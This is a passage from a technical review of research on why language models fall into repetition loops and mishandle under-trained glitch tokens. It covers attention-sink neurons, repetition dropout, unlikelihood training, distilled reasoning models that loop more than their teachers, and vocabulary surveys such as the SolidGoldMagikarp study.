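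Yona and colleagues tested whether the sink neurons cause the extreme norms by setting their activations to zero. The norms fell sharply for both the first token and the repeated tokens in all four models they examined, which shows that the same neurons cause the extreme norms in both cases. But zeroing them is too crude a fix, because it also removes the sink that the model needs.

Their repair is more selective. It records a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where no sink should form, and uses that value at every later position, so the first token keeps its large norm. In their example, the first version of Llama then kept repeating the word "company" as the prompt asked. The table gives the number of copies needed to create a false sink and the repair's effect on five standard benchmarks.

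| Model | Copies needed | Change in benchmark scores after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | −1.83 to +0.26 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | −0.18 to +0.97 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | −1.11 to −0.48 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | not tested |

The researchers call these changes negligible. Most are small, but Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, so the repair may make that model slightly worse. A bigger problem is that the researchers give only examples of the effect on the text, and don't report how often models drifted before and after the repair. The evidence that sink neurons cause the extreme norms is therefore stronger than the evidence that fixing the norms reliably fixes the text.

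The account also correctly predicts the effect of a new input with no repeated words. Different heads in Llama 2's first layer handle different groups of tokens, so two dissimilar tokens from the same group should also disrupt the layer. The pair "Sch Com" produced norms of 18.4 and 16.5, far above those of ordinary tokens. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often such pairs make a model write something strange, and only Llama 2's first layer worked in exactly this way.

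The repair suggests that the drift came from an error in how the network processed the input rather than from a competing aim, such as refusing a tedious request or writing about something more interesting. Changing how the network marks the start of a text was enough to restore the repetition in the example, so the rest of the network could still do what the prompt asked.

### Repetition that makes a word less likely

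Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found another exception to the idea that each copy of a word adds to its probability. Wang put up to 30 copies of a noun in the prompt and measured the noun's probability in two places. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and then leveled off, as in Xu and colleagues' tests. But after a new clause, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", the probability rose at first and then fell as the number of copies grew.

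For Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability in the new clause fell from 22.3 percent after three copies to 6.5 percent after 30. In all 13 models, the probability for the typical word fell between 14 and 73 percent from its peak, though in one model the average across words never declined. Wang tested the position immediately after the copies in only three models.

This is an informal version of blocking a behavior to see whether the system reaches the same result another way. A model that aimed to say the word should have said it in the new clause, where it would fit easily. The copying seems instead to depend on being able to continue the same string. The evidence is not conclusive, because the word was still far more likely than it would have been without the copies. In the four models where Wang made that comparison, its probability was between 4 and 26 percent after 30 copies, compared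 with less than 0.1 percent without them.

Wang's measurements also show that heavy attention to repeated text doesn't necessarily make a model repeat it, which is a reason for caution about the attention maps from looping models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of attention on the repeated words grew from about 11 percent with three copies to 47 percent with 30, yet the word became less likely in the new clause. Wang made no changes inside the networks, so these results cannot identify the mechanism responsible.

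### What an ablation can establish

An ablation shows that a part contributes to a behavior under the conditions of the experiment, but not that the behavior has no goal. Cutting the nerves to a mouse's legs would stop it from reaching cheese, but wouldn't show that it hadn't wanted the cheese. If a language model did repeat itself for a purpose, it would still need some circuit to do the copying, and switching off that circuit would end the loop.

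Removing a part of the network also removes its useful functions. A model without its induction heads might fail to stay on topic and repeat itself more, which would make the heads appear to protect against loops. An activation of zero may also be abnormal for the network. Comparisons with random neurons, like Hiraoka and Inui's, reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

The internal evidence directly supports the idea that these failures come from useful circuits operating in the wrong context. Induction heads help models follow patterns, and attention sinks help them write fluently. During a failure, both seem to work as usual, but on text where that doesn't help. Xu and colleagues proposed a similar explanation based on the output alone, in which the model applies a copying shortcut where it should not.

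These studies support the "no goal" explanation only indirectly. In the test of Orseau and colleagues, a copying rule and the goal of matching earlier text can explain a loop equally well, so the result depends on the priors. Finding a circuit that does the copying makes the copying rule more than a convenient description, but the same circuit would also carry out the matching goal, so the finding does not separate the two explanations. It does undermine explanations that involve a richer goal, such as avoiding a question, because copying requires only the earlier tokens and no information about what the repetition would achieve.

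That argument is strongest for the kinds of repetition in which researchers have found the responsible parts. The neurons Hiraoka and Inui identified account for only a minority of loops, and Mahaut and Franzon found no defined circuit for natural ones. Hiraoka and Inui switched neurons off in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and Yona and colleagues did so in models of up to 8 billion. No comparable intervention has yet isolated the parts responsible for loops in reasoning models, which can repeat ideas before they repeat any words.

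## Training experiments and model comparisons: whether data or network causes loops

Switching off part of a trained network can show that the part sustains a loop, but not why training produced a network that loops. The cause may be the training text, since human writing contains repetition, or it may be how the network learns from that text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have trained networks on altered text, changed what the training rewards, and compared different networks trained on the same text.

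### Sorting the training text by repetition

The most direct evidence for the data explanation comes from *Repetition In Repetition Out*, by Li, Lan and colleagues. They measure repetition with a simple score:

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-token sequences) / (total number of n-token sequences).

For example, "the cat sat and the cat ran" contains six pairs of neighboring words. Only five are distinct, because "the cat" appears twice, so the sentence's rep-2 is 1 − 5/6, or about 17 percent.

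The researchers took text from Wikipedia, the web, legal documents, biomedical papers and arXiv. They sorted the passages in each collection by rep-2, split them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 network from scratch on each part. Each model then continued passages from its collection's full test set with greedy decoding. In all five collections, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text.

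Sorting by repetition also sorts by subject and style, since a list of match results repeats more than an essay does. Subject seems to matter, because models trained on different collections could differ in their output even when their training text had the same rep-2. The models also repeated themselves more than ten times as much as their training text, which is a bigger problem for the data explanation. When the researchers trained a network on all of Wikitext-103, its output had a rep-2 of 47 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for human text. Repetition in the data can't account for that increase by itself. Greedy decoding probably contributes, and the network's own tendency to copy may too.

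The same researchers tested whether instruction tuning reduces loops because of the text it uses. Llama 2 7B's rep-2 fell from 48 percent to 15 percent after tuning on Alpaca, a set of requests and replies with little repetition. Tuning the model on 50,000 Wikipedia sentences rewritten as instructions instead raised its rep-2 to 54 percent, so the instruction format doesn't prevent loops on its own. Alpaca may reduce loops because it contains little repetition, but it also teaches a model to answer requests, which the Wikipedia sentences do not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

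Repetition in Meta's OPT models fell sharply as the networks grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but fell only slightly beyond that size. The model with 66 billion parameters still repeated itself heavily.

### Hiding repeated words during training

Li, Lan and colleagues introduced "repetition dropout", which limits the network's access to repetition without changing the text, and only during training. For each pair of tokens that occurs more than once in a passage, there is a 60 percent chance that a given layer cannot attend to any of its occurrences. The network still has to predict the repeated words, but often without seeing the earlier copies.

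Any restriction on attention might change how a model writes, so the researchers also trained models with the same number of tokens hidden at random. The table gives rep-2 for text generated by greedy decoding, and the last column shows how well each model predicts real text.

| Training method | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw (legal text) | OpenWebText2 (web pages) | Perplexity on Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
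| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% | 23.5 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% | |

Hiding repeated tokens reduced looping much more than hiding random ones, so most of this looping depends on what the network learns from earlier copies. This is stronger evidence than the sorted collections provide, because all the models were trained on the same words.

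The method also made the models worse at predicting real text, and hiding more of the repetition made them worse still. Human writers repeat words for good reasons. The researchers examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikitext-103 and classed about half as grammatical. The rest were split about equally between stock phrases such as "pair of" and words tied to the subject, such as the name of a lobster species in an article about it. Hiding the earlier occurrence noticeably lowered the model's probability for the subject words but not for the others. The network therefore seems to use copying mainly to keep track of what a text is about.

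Text that looped less could still be unreliable. In one example, a larger GPT-2 model with ordinary fine-tuning kept writing that early modernist poets were influenced by early modernist poets. The version trained with repetition dropout went on to describe a translation by "John W. D. Rockefeller", published in 1904. It called this the first English translation of the text, just after dating another to 1891. This single example resembles the trade-off that Ivgi and colleagues found at higher temperatures, where models repeated less and invented more.

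Repetition dropout is also less clearly an experiment on data than the paper suggests. It left the text unchanged and limited the network's access to it. The method could equally be described as a way to stop the network from developing strong copying circuits, such as induction heads, and the results would look the same under either description.

### Penalizing repeats

An earlier explanation is that the training objective causes loops. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that ordinary training has two flaws. It improves the probabilities of all possible next tokens, although greedy decoding uses only the most probable one. It also teaches the model to predict the next token of human text but never corrects text the model writes itself.

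The model was biased toward repetition even when it was reading human text. Its top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, while the actual next word did so 49 percent of the time.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ_c log(1 − p(c)).

The sum covers every earlier token in the passage except the correct next one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the text so far is "French, Spanish, Italian," and the next word is "and". The penalty applies to any probability the model gives to "French", "Spanish" or "Italian". A probability of 10 percent for "Spanish" adds 0.11 to the loss when α is 1, and a probability of 90 percent adds 2.3.

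A second version of the penalty uses the model's own writing. The model continues a passage with greedy decoding, and the penalty applies to tokens in any sequence that repeats one it has already written. This version needed only 1,500 updates after ordinary training. The table gives the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedy continuations.

| Training on Wikitext-103 | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
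|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Penalty while reading human text | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | |

Training on the model's own text had a greater effect, which supports the idea that exposure bias contributes to loops. It is also evidence against the transformer design making loops unavoidable, since every row used the same design. But the penalty acts directly on repetition, so it could reduce loops whatever caused them.

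Li, Lan and colleagues reinterpret this result as further evidence for the data explanation. Their networks with repetition dropout were still trained on the ordinary objective but looped far less, so that objective isn't enough to cause severe looping. They suggest that the unlikelihood penalty works because it discourages repeated words, among other tokens, and so stops the network from relying on repetition.

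They tested this idea on a related method called ScaleGrad, which favors words that have not yet appeared in the passage. ScaleGrad reduced rep-2 from 47 to 12.5 percent when applied to the whole text, and to 17.5 percent when applied only to repeated words, which make up 19 percent of the text. Applying it to the same number of random words was less effective, at 23 percent, but still achieved more than two-thirds of the full reduction, so the benefit doesn't come entirely from penalizing repetition in the data. They did not run the same comparison on unlikelihood training itself.

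More recent work on a much larger model suggests that clean examples can help without an explicit penalty. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted to read text one byte at a time. Fine-tuning it on 200 long passages without loops reduced the repetition rate on a long Chinese task from 20 percent to zero. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 513 long Chinese texts reduced repetition on English inputs from two cases in ten to one in ten. These samples are small, and the model's developers still list repetition as an unsolved problem. Telling the model not to repeat itself had no effect.

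### Students that loop more than their teachers

Reasoning models provide a different kind of evidence, because many of them learned from text written by another model. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to every problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same string of 30 tokens at least 20 times. The table gives the results at a temperature of zero.

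| Model | Model it learned to imitate | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

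The strict definition excludes ordinary reuse of a formula. When the researchers counted any string of 10 tokens that appeared 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose to 49 percent. They read responses that only the looser definition had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms.

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping on LoopBench, but the two results are compatible because their comparison was across families, which differ in much more than size.

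The training data alone don't easily explain why a student model loops more than its teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that a major cause is "errors in learning", meaning systematic differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the network learns.

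The data can still matter under this argument. Reasoning traces contain many restatements, checks and fresh starts, and the researchers suggest that this is why some reasoning models loop heavily while comparable instruction-tuned models hardly loop. The teacher may have given the student many examples of going back over a point but few of endless loops.

Problem difficulty also affects how often models loop. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of its attempts at harder problems and 13 percent of its attempts at easier ones. Difficulty was measured by the model's own accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Since they reached the answer more often on easy problems, they had more chances to get stuck this way. A loop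 that starts after the model has solved the problem is hard to explain by the problem's difficulty or by a wish to avoid it.

### Giving the teacher the student's text

Pipis and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the text the same. In one problem, the letters A to L form six pairs, and each pair becomes a two-letter word in alphabetical order. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then began restating how a pair becomes a word and never stopped.

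The researchers cut the response just before the final loop and had both models continue the same truncated text five times with greedy decoding. All of the student's continuations looped, but none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained an insight needed for the solution. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and in only one of the student's.

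The result was different on a second problem, in which the student had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. The teacher continued from the contradiction five times and found the mistake each time. The student later got out of this loop but fell into another, in which it kept listing the same sums of three digits. When the teacher continued from there five times, it also looped each time.

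By that point, the text already contained a good deal of circular reasoning. Enough of it may keep a network looping even if that network would not have started the loop itself. This fits the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured, but two problems are too few to tell how common the effect is.

### When the next step is hard to learn

To explain how a student could loop when its teacher doesn't, Pipis and colleagues consider a point where the text can either make progress or go back. Suppose there are *n* equally common kinds of context, each with a different correct step forward. In every context, the training text takes the correct step with probability 1 − *p* and goes back with probability *p*. Going back is easy to learn because it is the same step in every context.

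Now suppose the student cannot tell the contexts apart. It has to use one set of probabilities for all of them: *q*₀ for going back and *q*₁ to *q_n* for the possible steps forward. Its average loss is

loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ_i log q_i.

The loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each step occurs in the training text as a whole, which gives

q₀ = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n.

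This is their Proposition 3.1. The student learns the right probability for going back but has to divide the probability of progress among all the steps it cannot distinguish. Its solution is a small-scale version of Kang and colleagues' optimal constant solution, the best answer for a network that has no access to its input. The table shows the result when the training text goes back 30 percent of the time.

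| Steps the student can't tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of going back | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Takes the correct step |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Moves forward, but has to guess |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.30 | Goes back |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Goes back |

With two possible forward steps, each has a higher probability than going back, so greedy decoding moves forward. With three, going back is the most probable choice, even though the student gives the forward steps a total probability of 0.70. If going back returns the model to the same decision, it will go back again.

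The researchers call this pattern "risk aversion", but nothing in the calculation represents risk or a preference for safety. The student goes back because greedy decoding compares individual steps without accounting for their combined probability. The proposition shows that output that looks like stalling can come from a model that predicts a text accurately but has not learned one step.

Sampling at *T* = 1 breaks the loop quickly. In the case with three possible steps, the model has only about a six-in-a-million chance (0.3¹⁰) of going back ten times in a row. But when it moves forward, it chooses the correct step only one time in three. A higher temperature therefore ends the loop, but the model still hasn't learned which step is correct.

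### The star graph

The proposition assumes a student that ignores the context completely. To see whether a real transformer behaves similarly, Pipis and colleagues trained networks with about 85 million parameters on a puzzle adapted from work by Bachmann and Nagarajan.

The puzzle is a map shaped like a star. A start point leads to a central point, and several separate paths run from the center to different end points, one of which is the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write a route. Only the center has more than one way forward. The right choice there depends on which path leads to the goal several steps later, and networks trained to predict the next token have trouble learning to make it.

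The training routes moved one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, a student that learned these probabilities perfectly would go straight to the goal. With five paths, a student that couldn't choose between them would give each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 at the center, so it would jump back to the start, which has a probability of 0.3.

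With five long paths, the trained networks mostly alternated between the start and the center under greedy decoding. They reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of tests, while choosing a path at random would succeed in 20 percent. With five shorter paths, the correct choice was easier to learn, and the networks solved nearly every puzzle without looping.

Smaller networks also looped more. On a version of the puzzle with short paths, the full network never looped under greedy decoding. A 14-million-parameter network jumped from the center back to the start about 10 times per test on average, and a 7-million-parameter network did so about 53 times. Both small networks also overestimated the probability of jumping back, which Proposition 3.1 does not predict. The researchers suggest that networks may favor simple, common actions before they have learned harder ones, but leave this for future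 work.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The software in the original experiments had failed to exclude filler tokens during training, so the researchers retrained the networks. This changed some details but not the main conclusions.

### Making the same choice again

Networks can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the star puzzle, the training routes followed a randomly chosen path from the center to its end and returned to the start if the goal was not there. A network that learned perfectly from these routes would give each of the five paths a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the center.

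The trained network came close, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. If it gives one path a probability of 0.21 and the others slightly less, greedy decoding chooses that path every time. On average, the network visited its most frequent path about 12 times per test, and it reached the goal in only 44 percent of tests. Pipis and colleagues compare this to the student that kept making the same mistake about divisibility by 22.

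Self-reinforcement cannot fully explain this. Each visit leaves another copy of the chosen option in the text, but the second most probable option was also the same on consecutive visits 60 percent of the time, even though greedy decoding never chose it. The network's errors were therefore partly built into the probabilities it had learned.

A small change to the training text removed these loops. The researchers lowered the probability of choosing a path again by 0.1 once a route had included it, and divided that 0.1 among the untried paths. A network trained on these routes reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never tried the same path twice. The tendency to repeat an error came from the network, but changing the data stopped the loops.

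Data could also make loops worse. The researchers returned to the puzzle with the hard choice at the center and replaced one training example in a thousand with a route that looped endlessly between start and center. Each time the resulting network jumped back, it assigned a higher probability to doing so again, until the probability approached 1. Without the looping examples, the probability did not build up. Large collections of web text could plausibly contain a similar share of looping text, although this experiment used a small system and does not establish that real language models learn to reinforce their own loops this way.

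### Why a higher temperature is only a stopgap

The star puzzles also show when random sampling is an adequate remedy. In the version where all paths were equally good guesses, the network's probabilities were nearly right. At *T* = 1, its routes averaged 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for the training process, and about 99 percent reached the goal.

The result was worse when the network could not identify the correct path. For this test, the researchers used training routes that sometimes explored wrong paths, so the network could learn to recover from a bad guess. At *T* = 1, the loops had mostly gone, but the network's routes averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. Within the length limit, 72 percent of its routes reached the goal.

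Real models show a similar difference. At higher temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students mostly stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. A developer who measures only the loop rate could therefore mistake a change in decoding for an improvement in reasoning. Pipis and colleagues propose changing the training instead, for example by adding short hints to the teacher's text at the points that are hardest for the student. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) also proposes a training remedy, for models that use tools. It measures how much more often a student gets stuck than its teacher and trains the student to reduce that gap.

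The star puzzle remains an analogy for mathematical reasoning. Researchers can list every possible step in the puzzle and know its correct probability, but a step in a real response can be worded in many ways, and several causes may operate together. The continuations from the two contest problems are consistent with the proposed mechanisms but can't show how many real loops those mechanisms explain.

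### The same text, different networks

If the training text determined whether a model loops, different networks trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga tested a version of this prediction in the survey of 17 existing models. As in the companion study, each model continued random openings with only the last two tokens as input. The survey recorded how often a run settled on a token that the model then kept predicting, and which token the runs reached most often.

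The most useful comparison is between models of similar size trained on the Pile. RWKV and Mamba carry information forward in a compact running memory, whereas transformers attend to every earlier token.

| Model | Parameters | Runs that settle on one repeated token | Most common endpoint | Runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43.2% | Line break | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5.2% | "side" | 46.4% |
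| RWKV | 169 million | 0% | Line break | 47.4% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% | "The" | 57.3% |

Only Pythia often settled on a single token. GPT-Neo is also a transformer, so the transformer design alone can't explain the difference. It also held across model sizes. In four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, 37 to 80 percent of runs settled on one token, compared with at most 5 percent in three GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion.

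The larger GPT-Neo models and all the Pythia models most often reached the same token, the line break, but Pythia then produced another line break while GPT-Neo moved on to other tokens. Vera Zúñiga proposes that the share of runs that settle is roughly the share that reach the most common endpoint, multiplied by a factor near 1 if the model then predicts that token again and near 0 if it doesn't. The training text seems to determine which token a model reaches, and something in the network or its training determines whether the model stays there.

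This division is less clear outside the basic test. In Vera Zúñiga's companion study, which added a short text before the random tokens, at most four of nine models agreed on the most common endpoint for any text. The endpoint therefore depends on the combination of model and prompt, not on the training corpus alone.

### What the survey can say about loops

The survey is much weaker evidence about ordinary loops than the training experiments. A model that sees only two tokens cannot loop by copying a sentence it wrote earlier. Another reason for caution is that the companion study's results changed greatly with a longer context or a short added text.

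Some evidence also suggests that the test doesn't track loops in normal use. According to *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), an earlier test by Vera Zúñiga found no self-repeating endpoint in GPT-2 Medium, although 18 of 24 runs in a Pythia model ended on the line break. Yet GPT-2 Large looped in most of its greedy continuations in Holtzman and colleagues' tests. GPT-2 Medium is smaller, but it would be surprising if it were nearly immune to loops. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that nobody has established how the two-token measure relates to repetition in generated text.

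The design is observational too. The models share a corpus but differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order, any of which could affect whether one line break predicts another. Pythia was the only available family trained on the Pile that tended to settle, although eight of the 17 models did so overall. The contrast comes from one independent researcher, Vera Zúñiga, and would be more convincing if another group reproduced it.

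One version of Pythia was trained on the full Pile and another on a copy without near-duplicate documents. In the first, 46 percent of runs settled, compared with 43 percent in the second. This small difference is only weak evidence against the data explanation. The smaller corpus contained about 207 billion tokens and training used about 300 billion, so the second model was trained on much of its text twice, which brought back some of the repetition that the developers had removed. Removing duplicate documents also leaves repeated words within each document, which is the kind of repetition that Li, Lan and colleagues studied.

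### Where the explanations meet

Vera Zúñiga says that the survey cannot refute a training experiment, but the survey and the training experiments agree where they can be compared. *Repetition In Repetition Out* had already cast doubt on high-inflow words as the cause of loops. In the survey, the tokens that runs ended on had unusually high inflow in only one of 13 models when Vera Zúñiga compared them with equally frequent words.

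Both explanations also depend on copying circuits. The network has to be able to copy, and copying has to help it predict the training text. Vera Zúñiga cites Aoyama and Wilcox (2026), who found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether the network forms induction heads, the circuits that do this copying. If so, the data produces a circuit that many researchers treat as the network's contribution.

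It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of looping comes from the data and what percentage from the network. In the star puzzle with a hard choice, the network looped because the training text contained an easy way back and the network couldn't learn the way forward. Removing either condition would have prevented that loop. Li, Lan and colleagues are right that repetition in the data matters, but calling it the more fundamental cause goes beyond their evidence, since their most successful experiment changed what the network could do with the data.

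Researchers still disagree about how much networks trained on the same data differ in how often they loop. A clear test would be to train several network designs on each of the sorted collections from *Repetition In Repetition Out*, with the same tokenizer and training schedule, and count loops in their responses to ordinary prompts. If all the designs looped at similar rates when trained on the same collection, the data explanation would be much stronger. If their rates differed widely, researchers would need to find which feature of the network was responsible.

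## Vocabulary surveys: tokens that provoke strange output

Glitch tokens provoke strange output because the network learned too little about them, whereas loops depend on patterns it learned from its training text. Glitch tokens are also easier to count, because researchers can test every token in a finite vocabulary but not every prompt that might start a loop.

### The search that turned up SolidGoldMagikarp

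In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found these tokens by accident while developing a way to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. This work led them to study embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. Tokens with related meanings tend to have embeddings close together. The researchers grouped the embeddings with k-means clustering, then looked up the token nearest each group's center to see what the group had in common.

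The same few tokens kept appearing, and they had no obvious connection to the groups. They included " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (a leading space is part of the token). Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, where one token can be the nearest to the centers of several groups. The researchers had first guessed, incorrectly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings.

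Web searches explained little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about the tokens and found that it couldn't even repeat them. They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat each token in the vocabulary. Automatic matching confirmed that it had repeated all but a few thousand. The researchers gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374 of those tokens.

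Rumbelow and Watkins classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused group were mostly word fragments that ChatGPT completed. For example, it repeated "ysics" as "physics". They found no sharp boundary between normal and anomalous tokens, and they describe their final list of 141 as a starting point.

### Evasion, substitution and insults

The table gives some of davinci-instruct-beta's replies when asked to repeat a token.

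| Kind of reply | Token | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Another word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Wrong spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Ominous remark | " externalTo" | "They're not going to be happy about this." |
| Odd remark | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |

Other replies were evasions, such as "I can't hear you", or insults, some of them obscene. A few resembled security messages telling the user they were not authorized to see the information.

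The model gave the banana reply only about half the time. Otherwise it wrote "You are not a robot." The temperature was zero, so the same prompt should have produced the same text every time. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and tiny differences can arise between runs. These don't matter when one token is much more likely than the others, but when two are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks. The rest of the reply then depends on that choice. A near-tie could also explain why "StreamerBot" drew an insult on some attempts and an evasion on others.

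ChatGPT's replies also changed over time. It first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then a couple of weeks later as "406", and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark. On February 14, 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but that they could still get very strange replies from the older davinci-instruct model in OpenAI's testing interface.

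### One text for the tokenizer, another for the model

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed a partial explanation. OpenAI built the tokenizer from text scraped from the web but trained the models on more carefully selected text. If the training text left out the pages where a string was common, the vocabulary still included a token that rarely or never appeared in training.

Many of the strings come from sources a developer might well filter out, such as the code behind online shops and log files from games. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are the names of Reddit users who took part in a forum for counting upward. The token " davidjl" probably comes from another participant, davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2023).

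Land and Bartolo identify two further causes. One is that byte pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces it creates while building a long token, such as " TheNitrome" from " TheNitromeFan". Whenever the full name appears in a text, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the model seldom encounters the shorter one.

The other cause is that a single document can create a token. The text used to build the tokenizer for StarCoder2, a family of coding models, is public, so Land and Bartolo could look up where its odd tokens came from. Several tokens related to Swiss German dialects came from one file of solutions to a word game.

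### Reading the signs of missing training

Land and Bartolo's method for finding under-trained tokens has three steps:

1. Exclude tokens that cannot be tested properly. The researchers convert each token to text and tokenize that text again. If the result is a different token, ordinary text can never produce the original one. They also exclude tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by how little training their vectors seem to have had.
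3. Ask the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 percent, using several repetitive prompts that make this easy. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent in all of them.

The second step depends on the model's design. Most of the models tested have separate vectors for reading a token and for predicting it. Training on text changes a reading vector only when the token appears in the input. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the network's numbers slightly at every training step. If each step multiplies an unused vector by 0.99999, only 0.7 percent of its original length remains after 500,000 steps. A very short reading vector therefore suggests that the token rarely or never appeared in training.

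In other models, the same vector serves both purposes. Training then keeps lowering the score of tokens that are never the right prediction, which pushes their vectors in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused and call the result *u*. They then compare each token's vector, *e*, with this average:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so a small distance suggests missing training.

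The researchers checked the method on OLMo v1.7, a model whose training text is public. Both measures correlated closely with how often each token had appeared in training. When the researchers tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed. The shortlist of 993 tokens, about a fiftieth of the total, included 175 of those failures, or 92 percent.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share of vocabulary |
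|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

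The first four rows support the idea that under-trained tokens are more common when a model and its tokenizer are trained on different text. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has about three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. Pythia and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, and only 14 tokens failed. OLMo uses Pythia's tokenizer but was trained on other text, and its count is more than ten times as high as Pythia's.

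The mismatch can't explain everything, since Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B use the same tokenizer and their figures differ by a factor of four. The highest figures may be too low, because the method tests only 2 percent of the vocabulary and most of Qwen1.5's candidates failed the test. Land and Bartolo work at Cohere, which makes Command R+. The low count for Command R+ omits more than 1,400 emoji tokens that were clearly untrained but ordinary text could not produce.

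For commercial models with unpublished weights, the researchers tried tokens that had failed in public models with the same tokenizer, or that looked like leftover pieces. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some models replied with the wrong string and then could not distinguish it from the right one, and others began to repeat themselves. A few tokens caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models.

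### 7,895 tokens and a broader definition

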